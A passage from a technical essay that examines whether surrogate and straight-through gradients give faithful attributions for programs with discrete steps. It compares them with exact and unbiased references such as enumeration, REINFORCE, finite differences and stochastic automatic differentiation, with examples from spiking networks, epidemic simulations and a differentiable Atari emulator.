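| Fast sigmoid | 0.444 | 0.111 | +0.111 |
| Sigmoid | 0.235 | 0.105 | −0.080 |
| Triangle | 0.500 | 0 | +0.500 |

Raising the input by 0.1 makes only A fire, so the output rises by 1. Raising it by 0.3 makes both fire, so the output falls by 2. The attribution's correct sign depends on which change it is meant to explain, and the training results are irrelevant to that choice. These neurons are deterministic, so they have no noise that could determine a correct slope.

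Zenke and Vogels also tried leaving the reset out of the backward pass, as if a spike had no effect on its own neuron's later potential. This improved accuracy when they used the slope whose peak grows. They list why training works without the reset as an open question. For an attribution, the omission is an error, because the scores miss every effect that passes through a reset.

Training can at least rule out some surrogates. Yin and colleagues trained networks with quantized activations using the slope of the identity, the slope of max(0, x), and a clipped version of the second slope that is also zero above the quantization range. For ResNet-20 with four-bit activations, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 54.2%, 86.6% and 91.2%. For a smaller network trained on handwritten digits, also with four-bit activations, it was 99.0%, 99.3% and 99.2%. A harder task can therefore reveal a bad surrogate that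 trains well on an easy one. But the second and third surrogates gave nearly the same accuracy on the digits, even though the slope above the quantization range is 1 for one and 0 for the other.

### Random weights in the backward pass

Feedback alignment is a more extreme case, which changes the weights used in the backward pass rather than the slope. Ordinary backpropagation sends the output error back to earlier layers through the same weights that the forward pass used. In *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) replaced those weights in the backward pass with fixed random numbers.

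On handwritten digits, the test error averaged over 20 runs was 2.1% with random backward weights and 2.4% with the correct ones. With half of the connections removed at random from both the forward and the backward weights, the error was 2.4%. A network with three hidden layers of 1,500 random binary units reached 1.8%.

At the start of training, the backward weights contain no information about the forward ones. In a small linear network, the angle between the signal from the random backward weights and the correct signal began at about 90°, as expected for two unrelated directions. As an account of what each hidden unit contributed, the early signals were therefore close to noise, yet the training run that began with them succeeded.

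### What descent needs

Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019) point out in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* that a small enough step using the exact gradient always lowers the loss on the current example. Training can work with a much less accurate signal. According to Lillicrap and colleagues, the substitute signal need only lie within 90° of the correct one on average, although learning at a useful speed requires closer agreement.

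A surrogate gradient can be well under 90° from the true gradient and still give many wrong scores. Suppose the true gradient is (10, 1, 1, 1, 1) and the surrogate is (10, −1, −1, −1, −1). The angle between them is about 23°, and a small step along the surrogate lowers the loss about 92% as much as a step of the same length along the true gradient. The surrogate is therefore excellent for training, even though it gives the wrong sign for four of the five components when used as an attribution.

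Averaging over examples also hides errors. If a parameter's true gradient is 1 on every example, but the surrogate returns 4 on half of them and −2 on the other half, the average is still 1. Training proceeds with some extra noise, but half of the individual attributions have the wrong sign and the rest are four times too large. With Adam, even the relative sizes of different weights' gradients don't have to be correct, because it rescales each weight's gradient separately.

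An attribution has to get the sign and the order right for one case, and often the sizes as well.

### Proofs that straight-through training converges

Recent theory makes the role of averaging explicit. Jeong, Xin and Yin (2025), in *Beyond Discreteness*, study a two-layer network with binary weights and activations that learns from examples labelled by another network of the same form. For normally distributed inputs, they prove that the straight-through gradient over N examples is close to

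c · (current weights − correct weights)

where c is a positive constant, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Following this gradient therefore moves the weights towards the correct ones. For n weights, a number of examples proportional to n² is enough for the average of the weights over the run to identify the correct ones. To guarantee that training itself reaches the correct weights, their proof needs a number proportional to n⁴. An attribution for a single input has N = 1, where the theorem guarantees nothing.

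Even with enough examples, the formula does not measure a weight's importance. A weight that already has the correct value gets a gradient near zero, even though flipping it at the solution would raise the expected loss. If the labels contain noise, the surrogate gradient at the solution is almost never exactly zero, so training can repeatedly leave the correct weights and return to them. The method failed in experiments with other input distributions, though normalising the data helped.

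Ying's proof does not assume a normal distribution, because it works through the substitute loss described earlier. If a straight boundary separates two classes with a margin γ and no input is longer than R, one pass over n examples gives an expected error of at most R²/(γ²n). With R = 10γ and 10,000 examples, that is 1%. Training therefore provably produces a good classifier, even though the identity slope in this setting gives every hidden unit an update of the same size, whether the unit is active or silent.

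Poor training isn't reliable evidence about a surrogate either. *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Quantized Models with Straight-Through Estimator* (Ichikawa, Kashiwamura and Sakata, 2025) analyses a linear model that rounds both its weights and its inputs, with the identity slope as the surrogate throughout. The error plateaus and then drops sharply, and the plateau's length depends on the range of values that the rounding covers. Someone who stopped training during the plateau might blame the surrogate for an effect of the range.

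### Whether the network adapts to its surrogate

A reasonable objection is that training with a surrogate gradient may produce a network on which that surrogate works well, even if it would work poorly on an arbitrary network.

Feedback alignment provides the best evidence. As training went on, the angle between the random signal and the correct one shrank well below 90°, because the forward weights moved towards the random backward weights. The backward weights shape the updates to the first layer, which change the activity of the hidden units and therefore the updates to the output weights. Lillicrap and colleagues confirmed this by training the first layer with the output weights frozen, then the output weights with the first layer frozen. When they returned to the first layer, the random signals had become useful.

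Yin and colleagues started training from good solutions found with the two better slopes, but switched to the identity slope with a learning rate of only 0.00001. The loss rose within 20 epochs, and after further training at the normal rate the network ended at a much worse solution. Training can evidently move away from solutions that don't suit the surrogate, so the solutions where it settles may be ones that do.

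Neither result establishes that the attributions are faithful. The angle in feedback alignment never reached zero, and it describes the whole signal rather than any single score. *Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates* (2019) reports that the method works well in shallow networks but gets worse as they get deeper. The alignment is also between two sets of weights, so it doesn't make a slope match the effect of a full flip. Settling requires only that the surrogate gradients roughly cancel across the training examples, which can happen even when the errors on individual examples are large.

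For quantized weights, the equivalence of custom slopes is direct evidence against the reply. The two networks trained on digits agreed on 98% of their weights, so they perform almost the same computation. Where their scores rank the same weights differently, adaptation can't have made both sets of scores correct.

If a network was trained with a surrogate, its adaptation to that surrogate is a fair reason to compute attributions with the same one. This does not justify using surrogate gradients for software that nobody trained, such as the courier's price list or the Atari console.

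## Checking the gradient against an exact or unbiased reference

Comparing a surrogate gradient with a correct gradient can determine whether the surrogate is right, which training accuracy can't do. Correct gradients usually take too much computation to replace the surrogate, but a check only has to run on a few inputs or a small version of the program.

When a program makes random draws, the usual target is the derivative of its average output. In the running example, a switch comes on with probability p = 0.2 and the output is (b − 0.45)², so the correct derivative is 0.016 per unit of s. The methods below all arrive at this number, but they require very different amounts of computation.

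### Running every setting

With few switches, a program can run every combination of settings and add up the results:

derivative = Σ f(b) · ∂P(b)/∂s, summed over all settings b

P(b) is the probability of setting b. In the running example, as s increases, the probability of "on" rises at a rate of 0.16 per unit of s and the probability of "off" falls at the same rate. The derivative is exactly 0.3025 × 0.16 − 0.2025 × 0.16 = 0.016, with no sampling noise.

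The number of runs doubles with each extra switch, so twelve switches need 4,096 runs and thirty need about a billion. A version that needs fewer runs enumerates only the switch under study. It draws the other switches at random, runs the program with this switch off and then on, and multiplies the difference by p(1 − p). The average over repeated draws is still correct, and each draw takes two runs per switch. If the switch affects later draws, both runs have to continue to the end of the program.

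### The score-function estimator

The score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE, needs only one run per draw. It rewrites the sum above as an average over ordinary runs of the program:

derivative = average of f(b) · ∂log P(b)/∂s

For a switch with a sigmoid probability, the second factor is b − p. With p = 0.2, a draw of 0 gives 0.2025 × (−0.2) = −0.0405 and a draw of 1 gives 0.3025 × 0.8 = +0.242. The average is 0.8 × (−0.0405) + 0.2 × 0.242 = 0.016.

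The estimator never differentiates f, so the program after the switch can contain thresholds, lookups or anything else. The same runs also give the derivative for every switch at once. (If s affects the output by some smooth route as well, its ordinary derivative goes into the average too.)

The estimates vary widely between runs. The two possible values have opposite signs, and getting a standard error of 10% of the correct answer takes about 5,000 runs. Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from the output before multiplying by b − p can greatly reduce this variation. The baseline doesn't change the average estimate because b − p averages to zero. With the average output of 0.2225 as the baseline, the two possible values become 0.004 and 0.064, and 225 runs are enough for the same standard error.

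Score-function estimates vary more when a program has many random switches, because the estimate for each switch is multiplied by the whole output, including the part caused by other switches. Suppose a program tosses 100 coins, each with probability p of landing heads, and counts the heads. The average count rises by 100 per unit of p. At p = 0.5, a single score-function estimate of this gradient has a standard deviation of about 1,010, or 141 if the average count is subtracted from the output as a baseline.

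### Finite differences

Finite differences are the most familiar reference. Run the program at s and at s + ε, and divide the change in the average output by the step:

derivative ≈ [average f at s + ε − average f at s] / ε

The program can be a black box. But if the two sets of runs use independent random numbers, most of the difference between them is random noise. Dividing by ε amplifies that noise, so the variance grows as 1/ε². With ε = 0.01, the running example needs about 25 million runs.

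Sharing the random numbers removes most of this variance. Both runs use the same uniform number u, so the switch differs between them only if u falls in the narrow band where the step changes the outcome. The variance then grows as 1/ε, and about 125,000 runs are enough at the same step. Sharing fails if a changed switch alters how many random numbers the program uses, because later draws then no longer match between the runs. Giving each draw its own seed prevents this.

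A larger step reduces the scatter but measures the slope over a wider interval. The method also needs separate runs for each parameter. In a deterministic program, a small step almost never crosses a threshold, so finite differences almost always return zero. A step large enough to cross one is an intervention, and it measures a flip effect.

### Stochastic automatic differentiation

*Automatic Differentiation of Programs with Discrete Randomness* (Arya, Schauer and colleagues, 2022) starts from finite differences with shared random numbers and takes the limit as the step goes to zero. At a small step, the discrete outcome almost never changes, so ordinary finite differences waste nearly all of their runs. Stochastic automatic differentiation instead calculates the probability of a change, forces the change, and multiplies its effect by that probability.

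Each value X in the program carries three extra quantities. The first, δ, is its ordinary derivative with the random numbers held fixed. The second, w, is the rate at which the chance of a jump grows as the parameter moves. The third, Y, is the value after the jump. With these, the boundary-term formula from earlier becomes

derivative of the average = average of [δ + w · (Y − X)]

Suppose a coin that lands 1 with probability 0.6 has just landed 0. Raising the probability by a tiny ε would have turned this 0 into a 1 with probability ε/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5ε, so w is 2.5 and Y is 1. If the coin had landed 1, raising the probability couldn't have changed it, so w would be 0. The coin lands 0 in 40% of runs, so the average is 0.4 × 2.5 × 1 = 1, which is the correct derivative.

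In the running example, a draw of 0 has w = 1.25 per unit of p, or 0.2 per unit of s. The program evaluates the output at both settings, multiplies the difference of 0.10 by 0.2 and returns 0.02. A draw of 1 returns 0. The average is 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016, and with 25 draws the standard error is 10% of that average.

| Method | Program runs for a standard error of 10% | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Run every setting | 2 (exact) | none |
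| Score function | 5,000 | none |
| Score function with baseline | 225 | none |
| Finite differences, independent draws, ε = 0.1 | 258,000 | 3% |
| Finite differences, shared draws, ε = 0.1 | 12,700 | 3% |
| Finite differences, shared draws, ε = 0.01 | 125,000 | 0.3% |
| Stochastic automatic differentiation | at most 50 | none |

A program with many draws has too many possible jumps for it to be practical to follow them all. The probability of two jumps at once is of order ε², which vanishes in the limit, so the method needs to consider only one at a time. It also picks only one jump to follow, which Arya and colleagues call pruning. Their example program computes 2b + 3c, where b counts the heads in ten tosses of the 0.6 coin and c is one more toss. In one run, b was 6 and c was 0. An extra head in b would add 2 to the result and has a weight of 10, while a change in c would add 3 and has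 a weight of 2.5. The software picks the jump in b with probability 0.8 or the jump in c with probability 0.2, and gives the one it picks the combined weight of 12.5. The average is 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 37.5 = 27.5, the same as following both jumps with their own weights, 2 × 10 + 3 × 2.5.

The full demonstration program multiplies this result by two more factors. Its exact derivative, calculated by hand, is 203.04, and 1,000 estimates averaged 204.63 with a standard error of 1.25.

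For the count of 100 coins, the standard deviation of one estimate is 10, compared with 1,010 for the score function. Arya and colleagues prove that the variance grows in proportion to the number of tosses, while the score function's variance grows with the cube of that number. They also differentiated a random version of the Game of Life, a grid of 625 cells that live or die depending on their neighbours, and confirmed the result with finite differences. Their program looks up cells by whole number, so it has no direct relaxation.

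The method works forward from one input at a time, so a program with 10,000 inputs needs 10,000 passes. Its 2022 Julia package can't handle an if-statement that tests a discrete random value unless the programmer rewrites it as a table lookup. It also can't handle a coin toss written as "random number below p". Pruning adds variance to the gradient estimate when the competing jumps have different effects.

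### Smoothing the jump

Arya and colleagues offer a shortcut called smoothing, which gets all the derivatives from one backward pass. It replaces a rare full jump with a tiny change that always happens and has the same average size, so "1 more with probability 2.5ε" becomes "2.5ε more". The ordinary chain rule then applies. But smoothing uses the slope of the rest of the program to calculate its response to the tiny change, whereas the unsmoothed method computes its response to the full jump.

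For a switch, this gives the straight-through estimator. A draw of 0 can only flip up and a draw of 1 can only flip down, and the programmer can give the upward and downward flips any weights that sum to 1. Weights of 1 − p and p give the ordinary straight-through estimator with the sigmoid slope, which averages −0.08 in the running example. Equal weights give ReinMax. The unsmoothed method is correct with any of these weights.

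Smoothing adds little bias when the function that follows is nearly straight over a single jump. Arya and colleagues tested smoothing on the cube of a geometric random variable, which counts failures before a success. With a success probability of 0.01, the middle half of the counts lie between 28 and 137, a range over which the cube is strongly curved. The bias was still under 0.5%, because the alternative to a count of 100 is 99 or 101, and the cube is nearly straight over one step. A two-way switch has no nearby alternative, because its only other value is at the opposite end of its range.

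### Comparing the two gradients

With a reference in hand, the comparison depends on how someone will use the attribution. Suppose the reference and the surrogate give these scores to four parts of a program:

| Part | Reference | Surrogate | Relative bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 6.0 | 100% |
| B | 1.0 | 2.2 | 120% |
| C | 0.8 | 2.4 | 200% |
| D | −0.2 | 0.4 | wrong sign |

Sign agreement is the share of parts whose scores have the same sign as in the reference, here three out of four. It matters to anyone who uses the scores to say whether a part raised or lowered the output.

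Cosine similarity measures whether two gradients point the same way:

cosine = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² · √Σ bᵢ²)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Here it is 0.986, even though one score has the wrong sign and every other score is at least double what it should be. Multiplying the whole surrogate by a positive constant doesn't change it. Like the angles in the previous section, cosine similarity suits questions about training but is a weak test of an attribution.

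Rank correlation compares the order of the scores and ignores their sizes. The surrogate swaps B and C, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.8. Rank correlation is the relevant measure for someone who wants to find the ten most important parts.

Relative bias is the average surrogate gradient minus the reference gradient, divided by the reference gradient. It is the strictest measure and the only one here that supports a statement such as "B mattered a third as much as A". When a part's reference gradient is close to zero, relative bias is meaningless and absolute error is better.

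Noise in the reference gradient can make a good surrogate look bad. If the gradient has many components and the noise has the same norm as the true gradient, even a perfect surrogate will have a cosine similarity of only about 0.71 with the reference. Comparing two references computed from separate draws shows how much agreement is possible. Noise can also flip signs, so signs are worth comparing only for components where the reference is at least two standard errors from zero.

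Measuring the surrogate's bias requires averaging its gradient over draws too. An attribution from a single run includes both this bias and the surrogate's random variation, so it is worth repeating the comparison with single runs. In a network, comparing layer by layer prevents a large, accurate layer from hiding errors in a small one.

### Spiking neurons with noise

Gygax and Zenke (2024), in *Elucidating the Theoretical Underpinnings of Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, made the comparison by algebra. They simplified each spiking neuron to a unit without memory. The unit adds up its weighted inputs to get a potential u, and fires with probability

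sigmoid(β(u − θ))

where θ is the threshold and β sets the steepness. A high β means little noise, and as β grows the unit approaches a plain threshold.

For a single neuron, as for any threshold with logistic noise, a surrogate derivative is exact if its steepness β matches the noise. It also adds no scatter, because it depends on the potential and not on whether the neuron fired. A surrogate with a different steepness is wrong by a predictable amount. The slope at the threshold is β/4, so using β = 25 when the noise corresponds to β = 10 makes the score 2.5 times too large.

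The match no longer holds once another neuron follows. The backward pass multiplies one factor per layer, but the average of a product is not the product of the averages unless the factors are independent. These factors aren't independent, because whether a later neuron fires depends on which earlier ones fired. Gygax and Zenke describe the possible firing patterns as a tree, in which each forward pass follows one path. At each layer, the surrogate computes how the average response would change given the pattern that occurred in the previous layer, without running the other branches.

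They prove that this procedure is the same as the smoothed stochastic derivative, provided the surrogate's slope matches the noise. Smoothed derivatives are biased, so the surrogate is biased too. For example, suppose the steep sigmoid from the section on straight-through estimators gives a second neuron's firing probability. Because the sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends, a surrogate whose slope matches the noise exactly still misses nearly all of the first neuron's effect.

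Gygax and Zenke present the link between the noise and the surrogate's slope as theoretical support for surrogate gradients. For training, the link does reduce two arbitrary choices to one, because choosing the noise also determines the slope. For attribution, it shows where the error comes from but does not bound its size.

Adding noise to a deterministic network provides an average to differentiate, but the resulting reference may describe a network that performs the task poorly. In the paper's training experiments on a spoken-digit task with 20 classes, a network trained with noise reached 85.1% test accuracy and one trained without it reached 84.3%. The noisy network worked equally well with its noise switched off, but the deterministic one performed poorly once noise was added.

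Gygax and Zenke also compared the surrogate gradient of a deterministic network with the mean of 100 surrogate gradients from a noisy version. The two directions differed slightly. This suggests that replacing many random paths with one fixed path changes the gradient's direction little, but both gradients contain the smoothing bias, so comparing them does not measure that bias.

### A derivative with the wrong sign

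A deterministic spiking network has no useful true gradient to compare with. Gygax and Zenke got around this by building a tiny network out of steep sigmoids, which behave almost like thresholds but have ordinary derivatives. Writing σ for the sigmoid, the network computes

g = σ(100 · w · x)

h₁ = σ(100 · v₁ · g) and h₂ = σ(100 · v₂ · g)

y = σ(100 · (u₁h₁ + u₂h₂))

The input x is 1 and the weights are w = 0, v₁ = 0.05, v₂ = 0.1, u₁ = 1 and u₂ = −1. The question is how y responds to w. Raising w raises g, which raises both h₁ and h₂. The path through h₁ pushes the output up and the path through h₂ pushes it down, so the sign of the derivative depends on which path is stronger:

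u₁v₁ · (slope at h₁) + u₂v₂ · (slope at h₂)

All the other factors are positive. Since w is 0, g is 0.5. The inputs to the two sigmoids are therefore 100 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5 and 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5. The surrogate uses a steepness of 25 in the backward pass, as one would with a real threshold, so it evaluates the slopes at 0.625 and 1.25 instead.

| | Slope at h₁ | Slope at h₂ | Sum that decides the sign |
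|---|---|---|---|
| True derivative, steepness 100 | 0.0701 | 0.0066 | 0.05 × 0.0701 − 0.1 × 0.0066 = +0.0028 |
| Surrogate, steepness 25 | 0.2271 | 0.1731 | 0.05 × 0.2271 − 0.1 × 0.1731 = −0.0060 |

On the steep curve, h₂ is so close to saturation that it barely responds, so the path through h₁ contributes more to the derivative. On the flatter curve, both units seem to respond about equally, so the path through h₂ contributes more because its weight, v₂, is larger. Multiplying in the remaining factors gives a true derivative of +0.70 and a surrogate derivative of −2.98.

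A larger change confirms that the surrogate's sign is wrong. Raising w from 0 to 0.05 increases the output from 0.001 to 0.33. An attribution based on the surrogate would show w as lowering the output.

Gygax and Zenke chose these weights to produce a failure, so the example isn't evidence of how common failures are. But two opposing paths, with one unit further into saturation than the other, were enough to cause one. In this network, the surrogate gradient has the wrong sign at any steepness below about 42. Recomputing an attribution at several steepnesses would reveal the error only if at least one of them were above that.

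### Integrating around a loop

A function's gradient must add up to zero along any closed loop, because the function returns to its starting value. Gygax and Zenke used this to test whether a surrogate gradient could be the true gradient of some other function. They moved the weights of their small network around a circle and added up the derivative. The true derivative summed to zero, but the surrogate didn't at each steepness they tried. With finer steps, the surrogate's sum settled at a fixed nonzero value, which rules out rounding error as the cause.

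The surrogate is therefore not the gradient of any function, as Yin and colleagues had already noted for straight-through estimators. As a result, integrated gradients loses completeness, and its total attribution also depends on the path. With a true gradient, choosing a different path can change only how that total is divided among the inputs.

Take two thresholds that switch on when x and y are positive, and an output of 1 when both are on. The baseline is x = −1, y = −1 and the input is x = 1, y = 0.5, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Wrap each threshold separately in a straight-through estimator with the sigmoid slope. The derivative with respect to x is then the sigmoid slope at x if y is on, and 0 otherwise. Adding up along three paths gives:

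| Path | Score of x | Score of y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move x first, then y | 0 | 0.354 | 0.354 |
| Move y first, then x | 0.462 | 0 | 0.462 |
| Straight line | 0.148 | 0.185 | 0.333 |

None of the totals is close to 1. Going out along the first path and back along the second leaves −0.108, which is the failure the loop test detects. Rescaling the straight-line scores to sum to 1 would hide the gap without making the split between x and y more trustworthy.

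Using the soft function in the forward pass as well restores a true gradient, so every path gives the same total, 0.383, which is the change in the soft program's output. Anyone who reports integrated gradients for a program with discrete steps can at least print the sum of the scores beside the actual change in the output. A large gap means the scores do not divide up that change.

### How alignment changes with depth

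Errors in the slope multiply from layer to layer. In *Adaptive Surrogate Gradients for Sequential Reinforcement Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, Van den Berghe, Stroobants and colleagues (2025) measured this effect over 100 runs of a spiking network with four layers of 64 neurons. They used the fast-sigmoid slope, 1/(1 + k|x|)², and varied k from 1 (shallow) to 100 (steep). With a shallow slope, the gradients in the deep layers were larger, but their cosine similarity with the reference fell towards zero. They conclude that weight updates in deep networks become essentially random.

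The formula suggests why. With k = 100, the slope for a neuron 0.1 from its threshold is 7.9 times the slope for a neuron 0.3 away. With k = 1, it is only 1.4 times as large. Slopes multiply along a path, so a path through three of the nearer neurons gets about 500 times the weight of a path through three of the farther ones under the steep surrogate, but only 2.7 times the weight under the shallow one. After a few layers, the two surrogate gradients come largely from different paths.

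The measurement has a serious weakness. The network was deterministic and had no true gradient, so Van den Berghe and colleagues used the steepest surrogate, k = 100, as a stand-in. They therefore measured how much two surrogates differ, and a cosine near zero doesn't establish which of them is wrong, or whether both are. This is still a problem for attribution, because if two reasonable settings give unrelated scores in the deep layers, at most one of them can be right.

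The same study adds to the evidence that training performance is a poor guide to how accurate a surrogate gradient is. In supervised training, where the network imitated a drone controller, the slope made hardly any difference. In reinforcement learning, performance improved by a factor of 2.1 with shallow slopes, which gave the least aligned gradients, or with slopes that changed during training. Van den Berghe and colleagues attribute the gain from shallow slopes partly to the noise in the gradient, which makes the learner try more varied actions.

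### Sensitivity analysis of simulated populations

Users of agent-based models, the population simulations described earlier, often want the gradient itself to explain which parameter matters most and when. Methods that explore the whole range of d parameters need N(d + 2) simulations, with N in the hundreds or thousands, so a model with nine parameters could need 11,000. Quera-Bofarull and colleagues point out that a backward pass gives all the local sensitivities of one output from a single simulation.

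They tested the accuracy of those sensitivities in a simulated epidemic among 2,000 people. Each susceptible person becomes infected at random, with a probability that depends on the transmission rate and the share of their contacts who are infected. They compared four estimators of how the number of daily infections responds to the transmission rate and to the initial infection probability. The reference was finite differences, with the step size and number of runs tuned separately for each parameter. They ran the comparison first with everyone in contact with everyone else, then in a sparse random network with about ten contacts per person.

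| Estimator | Everyone in contact | About ten contacts each |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | close to reference | too large by orders of magnitude |
| Gumbel-softmax in the backward pass, temperature 0.1 | close | far too small, shrinking towards zero |
| Smoothed stochastic derivative | close | close for ten time steps, then drifts away |
| Stochastic automatic differentiation, ten samples | close | close throughout |

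When everyone is in contact with everyone else, one person's infection hardly changes anyone else's risk, and the simulation behaves almost like a smooth differential equation for the whole population. Replacing each random infection with its probability therefore introduces little error. In the sparse network, it matters who is infected, and the biased methods fail. The unbiased method took ten times as much computation as the straight-through estimator because it averaged ten samples.

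Quera-Bofarull and colleagues also use gradients to find when a quarantine has the most influence. The sensitivity to its start date is zero before the quarantine begins and largest around the time it starts. These results agree with finite differences, but they come from the model in which everyone is in contact. Even the straight-through estimator works on that model, so the results are not evidence that the same analysis would hold on a realistic contact network. A small test version of a program needs to keep whatever makes the full program hard to differentiate.

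Results were mixed for a second model, Sugarscape, in which 100 agents move around a grid, collect sugar and die if they run out. Gradients for the parameters that control initial wealth and metabolism matched the reference closely. Gradients for how far agents can see started close to it, then drifted and became more scattered. Quera-Bofarull and colleagues suggest that the effects of vision are hard to measure because they are small and involve a choice among categories. Their implementation also omits one of these effects from the gradient. An agent that sees further may move somewhere else and find different surroundings, but the gradient can't pass through the lookup that fetches those surroundings.

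The vision gradients were still good enough to fit the model to data, and the fitted distribution gave high probability to the true parameter values. In the epidemic model, gradients through the simulation worked better than a score-function method, which failed to identify some of the nine parameters. But finite differences are still the safer way to find out whether vision or metabolism has the larger effect on wealth.

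## Checking attributions on systems whose workings are known

When people have designed and documented a machine, we can check its wiring to see whether a part with a zero score is irrelevant or the gradient just had no path to it. Comparing a surrogate gradient with a reference can't distinguish these cases, because it only shows whether the number is right.

### A processor with every transistor mapped

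Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, argued for this kind of test by studying a chip the way neuroscientists study a brain. They used the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari 2600. Engineers had already photographed the chip and mapped its 3,510 transistors, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all of them, record any signal and break any part while the chip started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

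First they removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 each stopped only one or two. It would be misleading to call the ones that stopped only Donkey Kong "Donkey Kong transistors", because they belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. Their link to one game is unlikely to carry over to other games.

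Each of these removals gives a correct flip effect. An attribution that predicted all of them would be faithful for single removals in these three games, but it would still be a mistake to call one of the transistors a "Donkey Kong transistor". The removals show that the game doesn't start without that transistor, but they don't show what the transistor is for. Jonas and Kording could see the difference only because they knew the circuit.

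Recordings were misleading too. Five transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, although none of them is directly related to brightness. Granger causality tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another. It correctly showed that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results. But it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers in Pitfall, and in Donkey Kong it wrongly indicated communication between two parts of the instruction decoder that work independently.

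A failure on a machine whose workings are known is more informative than a success. The processor has one type of transistor, few modules and no randomness. If a method fails there, we have little reason to trust it on a messier system, whereas a method that succeeds may have been helped by the processor's simplicity.

Researchers who test attribution methods more often use artificial data than models whose workings they know. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021) uses artificial data to make image models rely on chosen objects, and tests ten attribution methods in seven such settings. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) tests nine methods on artificial images, tables and time series. It removes components from the data and takes the change in the model's output as each component's true importance.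 Both studies found significant limitations in the methods they tested, but they used learned networks whose internal steps are unknown, and neither study concerns surrogate gradients.

### Making a games console differentiable

Jonas and Kording couldn't test gradient methods, because a processor has no useful gradients. Maier and colleagues built their differentiable Atari 2600 to make such tests possible. They wrote two versions, one in Julia and one in JAX, so that they could find errors by comparing the two. Both reproduce the processor, the cartridge that holds the program, the 128 bytes of working memory and the graphics chip.

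To read from memory, the emulator multiplies every byte by 0 or 1 and adds up the results. If the memory holds (7, 40, 12, 9) and the program reads the third byte, the multipliers are (0, 0, 1, 0) and the sum is 12. The fixed-choice derivative with respect to the fetched byte is therefore 1.

A branch depends on a status flag f, which is 0 or 1. For a branch that jumps when the flag is set, the soft version computes

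g = sigmoid(α · z), with z = 2f − 1

next address = address without the jump + g · δ

Here δ is the length of the jump in bytes and α is the sharpness, which acts like an inverse temperature. A straight-through line then keeps the hard address in the forward pass.

The emulator selects each instruction with an ordinary hard switch, although it could use a softmax over all 256 possible codes. A cartridge byte that holds a colour can therefore receive a score, but a byte that holds an instruction code gets zero for its role in selecting the instruction, even if changing it would crash the game.

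Maier and colleagues prove that the soft version has exactly the same forward pass as the hard one, at any sharpness or temperature. Each building block returns the same value in both versions, since the multipliers pick out the same byte, the straight-through line returns the hard address, and the arithmetic is identical. The soft version stores its numbers as 32-bit floating-point numbers, which represent every whole number up to about 16.8 million exactly, and nothing in the console gets that large. So if the two versions agree before an instruction, they agree after it, and so on through the whole run.

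The proof doesn't show that the hard version is a correct Atari, so Maier and colleagues compared it with XITARI, an emulator that DeepMind released. In all 64 supported games, memory was identical over 30 frames and the pictures were identical over 60. The comparison also exposed a fault in XITARI. One game reads memory that nothing has yet written to, and XITARI filled that memory using the clock, so the game looked different on every run. Their Atari took about 137 hours of active work, much of it by AI coding agents, so building test systems of this kind no longer takes years.

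### What the sharpness changes

The exact forward pass does not determine the sharpness. To show how sharpness affects the gradient, Maier and colleagues used a soft branch to place a sprite on the left or right of the screen. With z fixed at 0.25, the gradient's relative strength was 0.53 at a sharpness of 2, 1.00 at 6 and 0.15 at 20. As in the courier example, the gradient rises and then falls as sharpness increases.

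The best sharpness depends on z, however. A z of 0.25 corresponds to a flag of 0.625, but a real flag is 0 or 1, which makes z either −1 or 1. The slope of the gate is α · g · (1 − g), which gives:

| Sharpness | Slope at z = 0.25 | Slope at z = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.015 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.00000004 |

For a real flag, a sharpness of 2 gives a gradient about 14 times as large as a sharpness of 6. For example, if a branch skips 20 bytes, changing its flag from 0 to 1 moves the next address by 20. The gradient with respect to the flag is 8.4 at a sharpness of 2 and 0.59 at a sharpness of 6.

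### The joystick in Space Invaders

Maier and colleagues tested the gradients on a Space Invaders scene from 35 seconds after the console started. The joystick moves the player's cannon by changing an integer screen column, so the naive gradient was zero everywhere.

They then drew the cannon with a smooth sampler, which divides the cannon's brightness between neighbouring columns. With this sampler, the gradient for pushing the joystick right fell entirely on the cannon, at the edges that move. They also asked the reverse, which joystick input would move the cannon to the right. The scores were +35.7 for right, −35.7 for left and 0 for up and down.

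These results agree with the wiring, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the sampler draws only the cannon, so a gradient that passes through it can hardly land anywhere else. Maier and colleagues also knew where the path was blocked and put the sampler there. Someone with an unfamiliar program would see only the zero and wouldn't know that a path was missing or where to repair it.

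The test covers one scene in one game. It scores the gradient's location, axis and sign, but not its size, so it doesn't show whether 35.7 predicts how much the picture changes after a real push. Maier and colleagues call it a proof of concept and say they do not rank attribution methods. Nobody seems to have published such a ranking using their emulators since.

A ranking would need a reference, which the emulator could supply quickly. The console has 128 bytes of memory, or 1,024 bits, and one ordinary graphics card can run 1,024 copies of it at a combined speed of about two million instructions per second. Flipping a different bit in each copy and running every copy for 3,000 instructions would therefore take about a second and a half. Researchers could then compare any attribution method with the true effect of every single-bit change in memory. To make the test fair, the people choosing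 the surrogates shouldn't see these effects first.

### Running the console without the correction

Maier and colleagues also removed the straight-through correction, so that the soft values affected the program itself. Each memory read then returned an average of the addressed byte and its neighbours, weighted by e^(−distance/T), where T is the temperature. The emulator rounded each result to a whole number before using it. The run stays exact as long as every result rounds to the right number, a condition simple enough to work out by hand.

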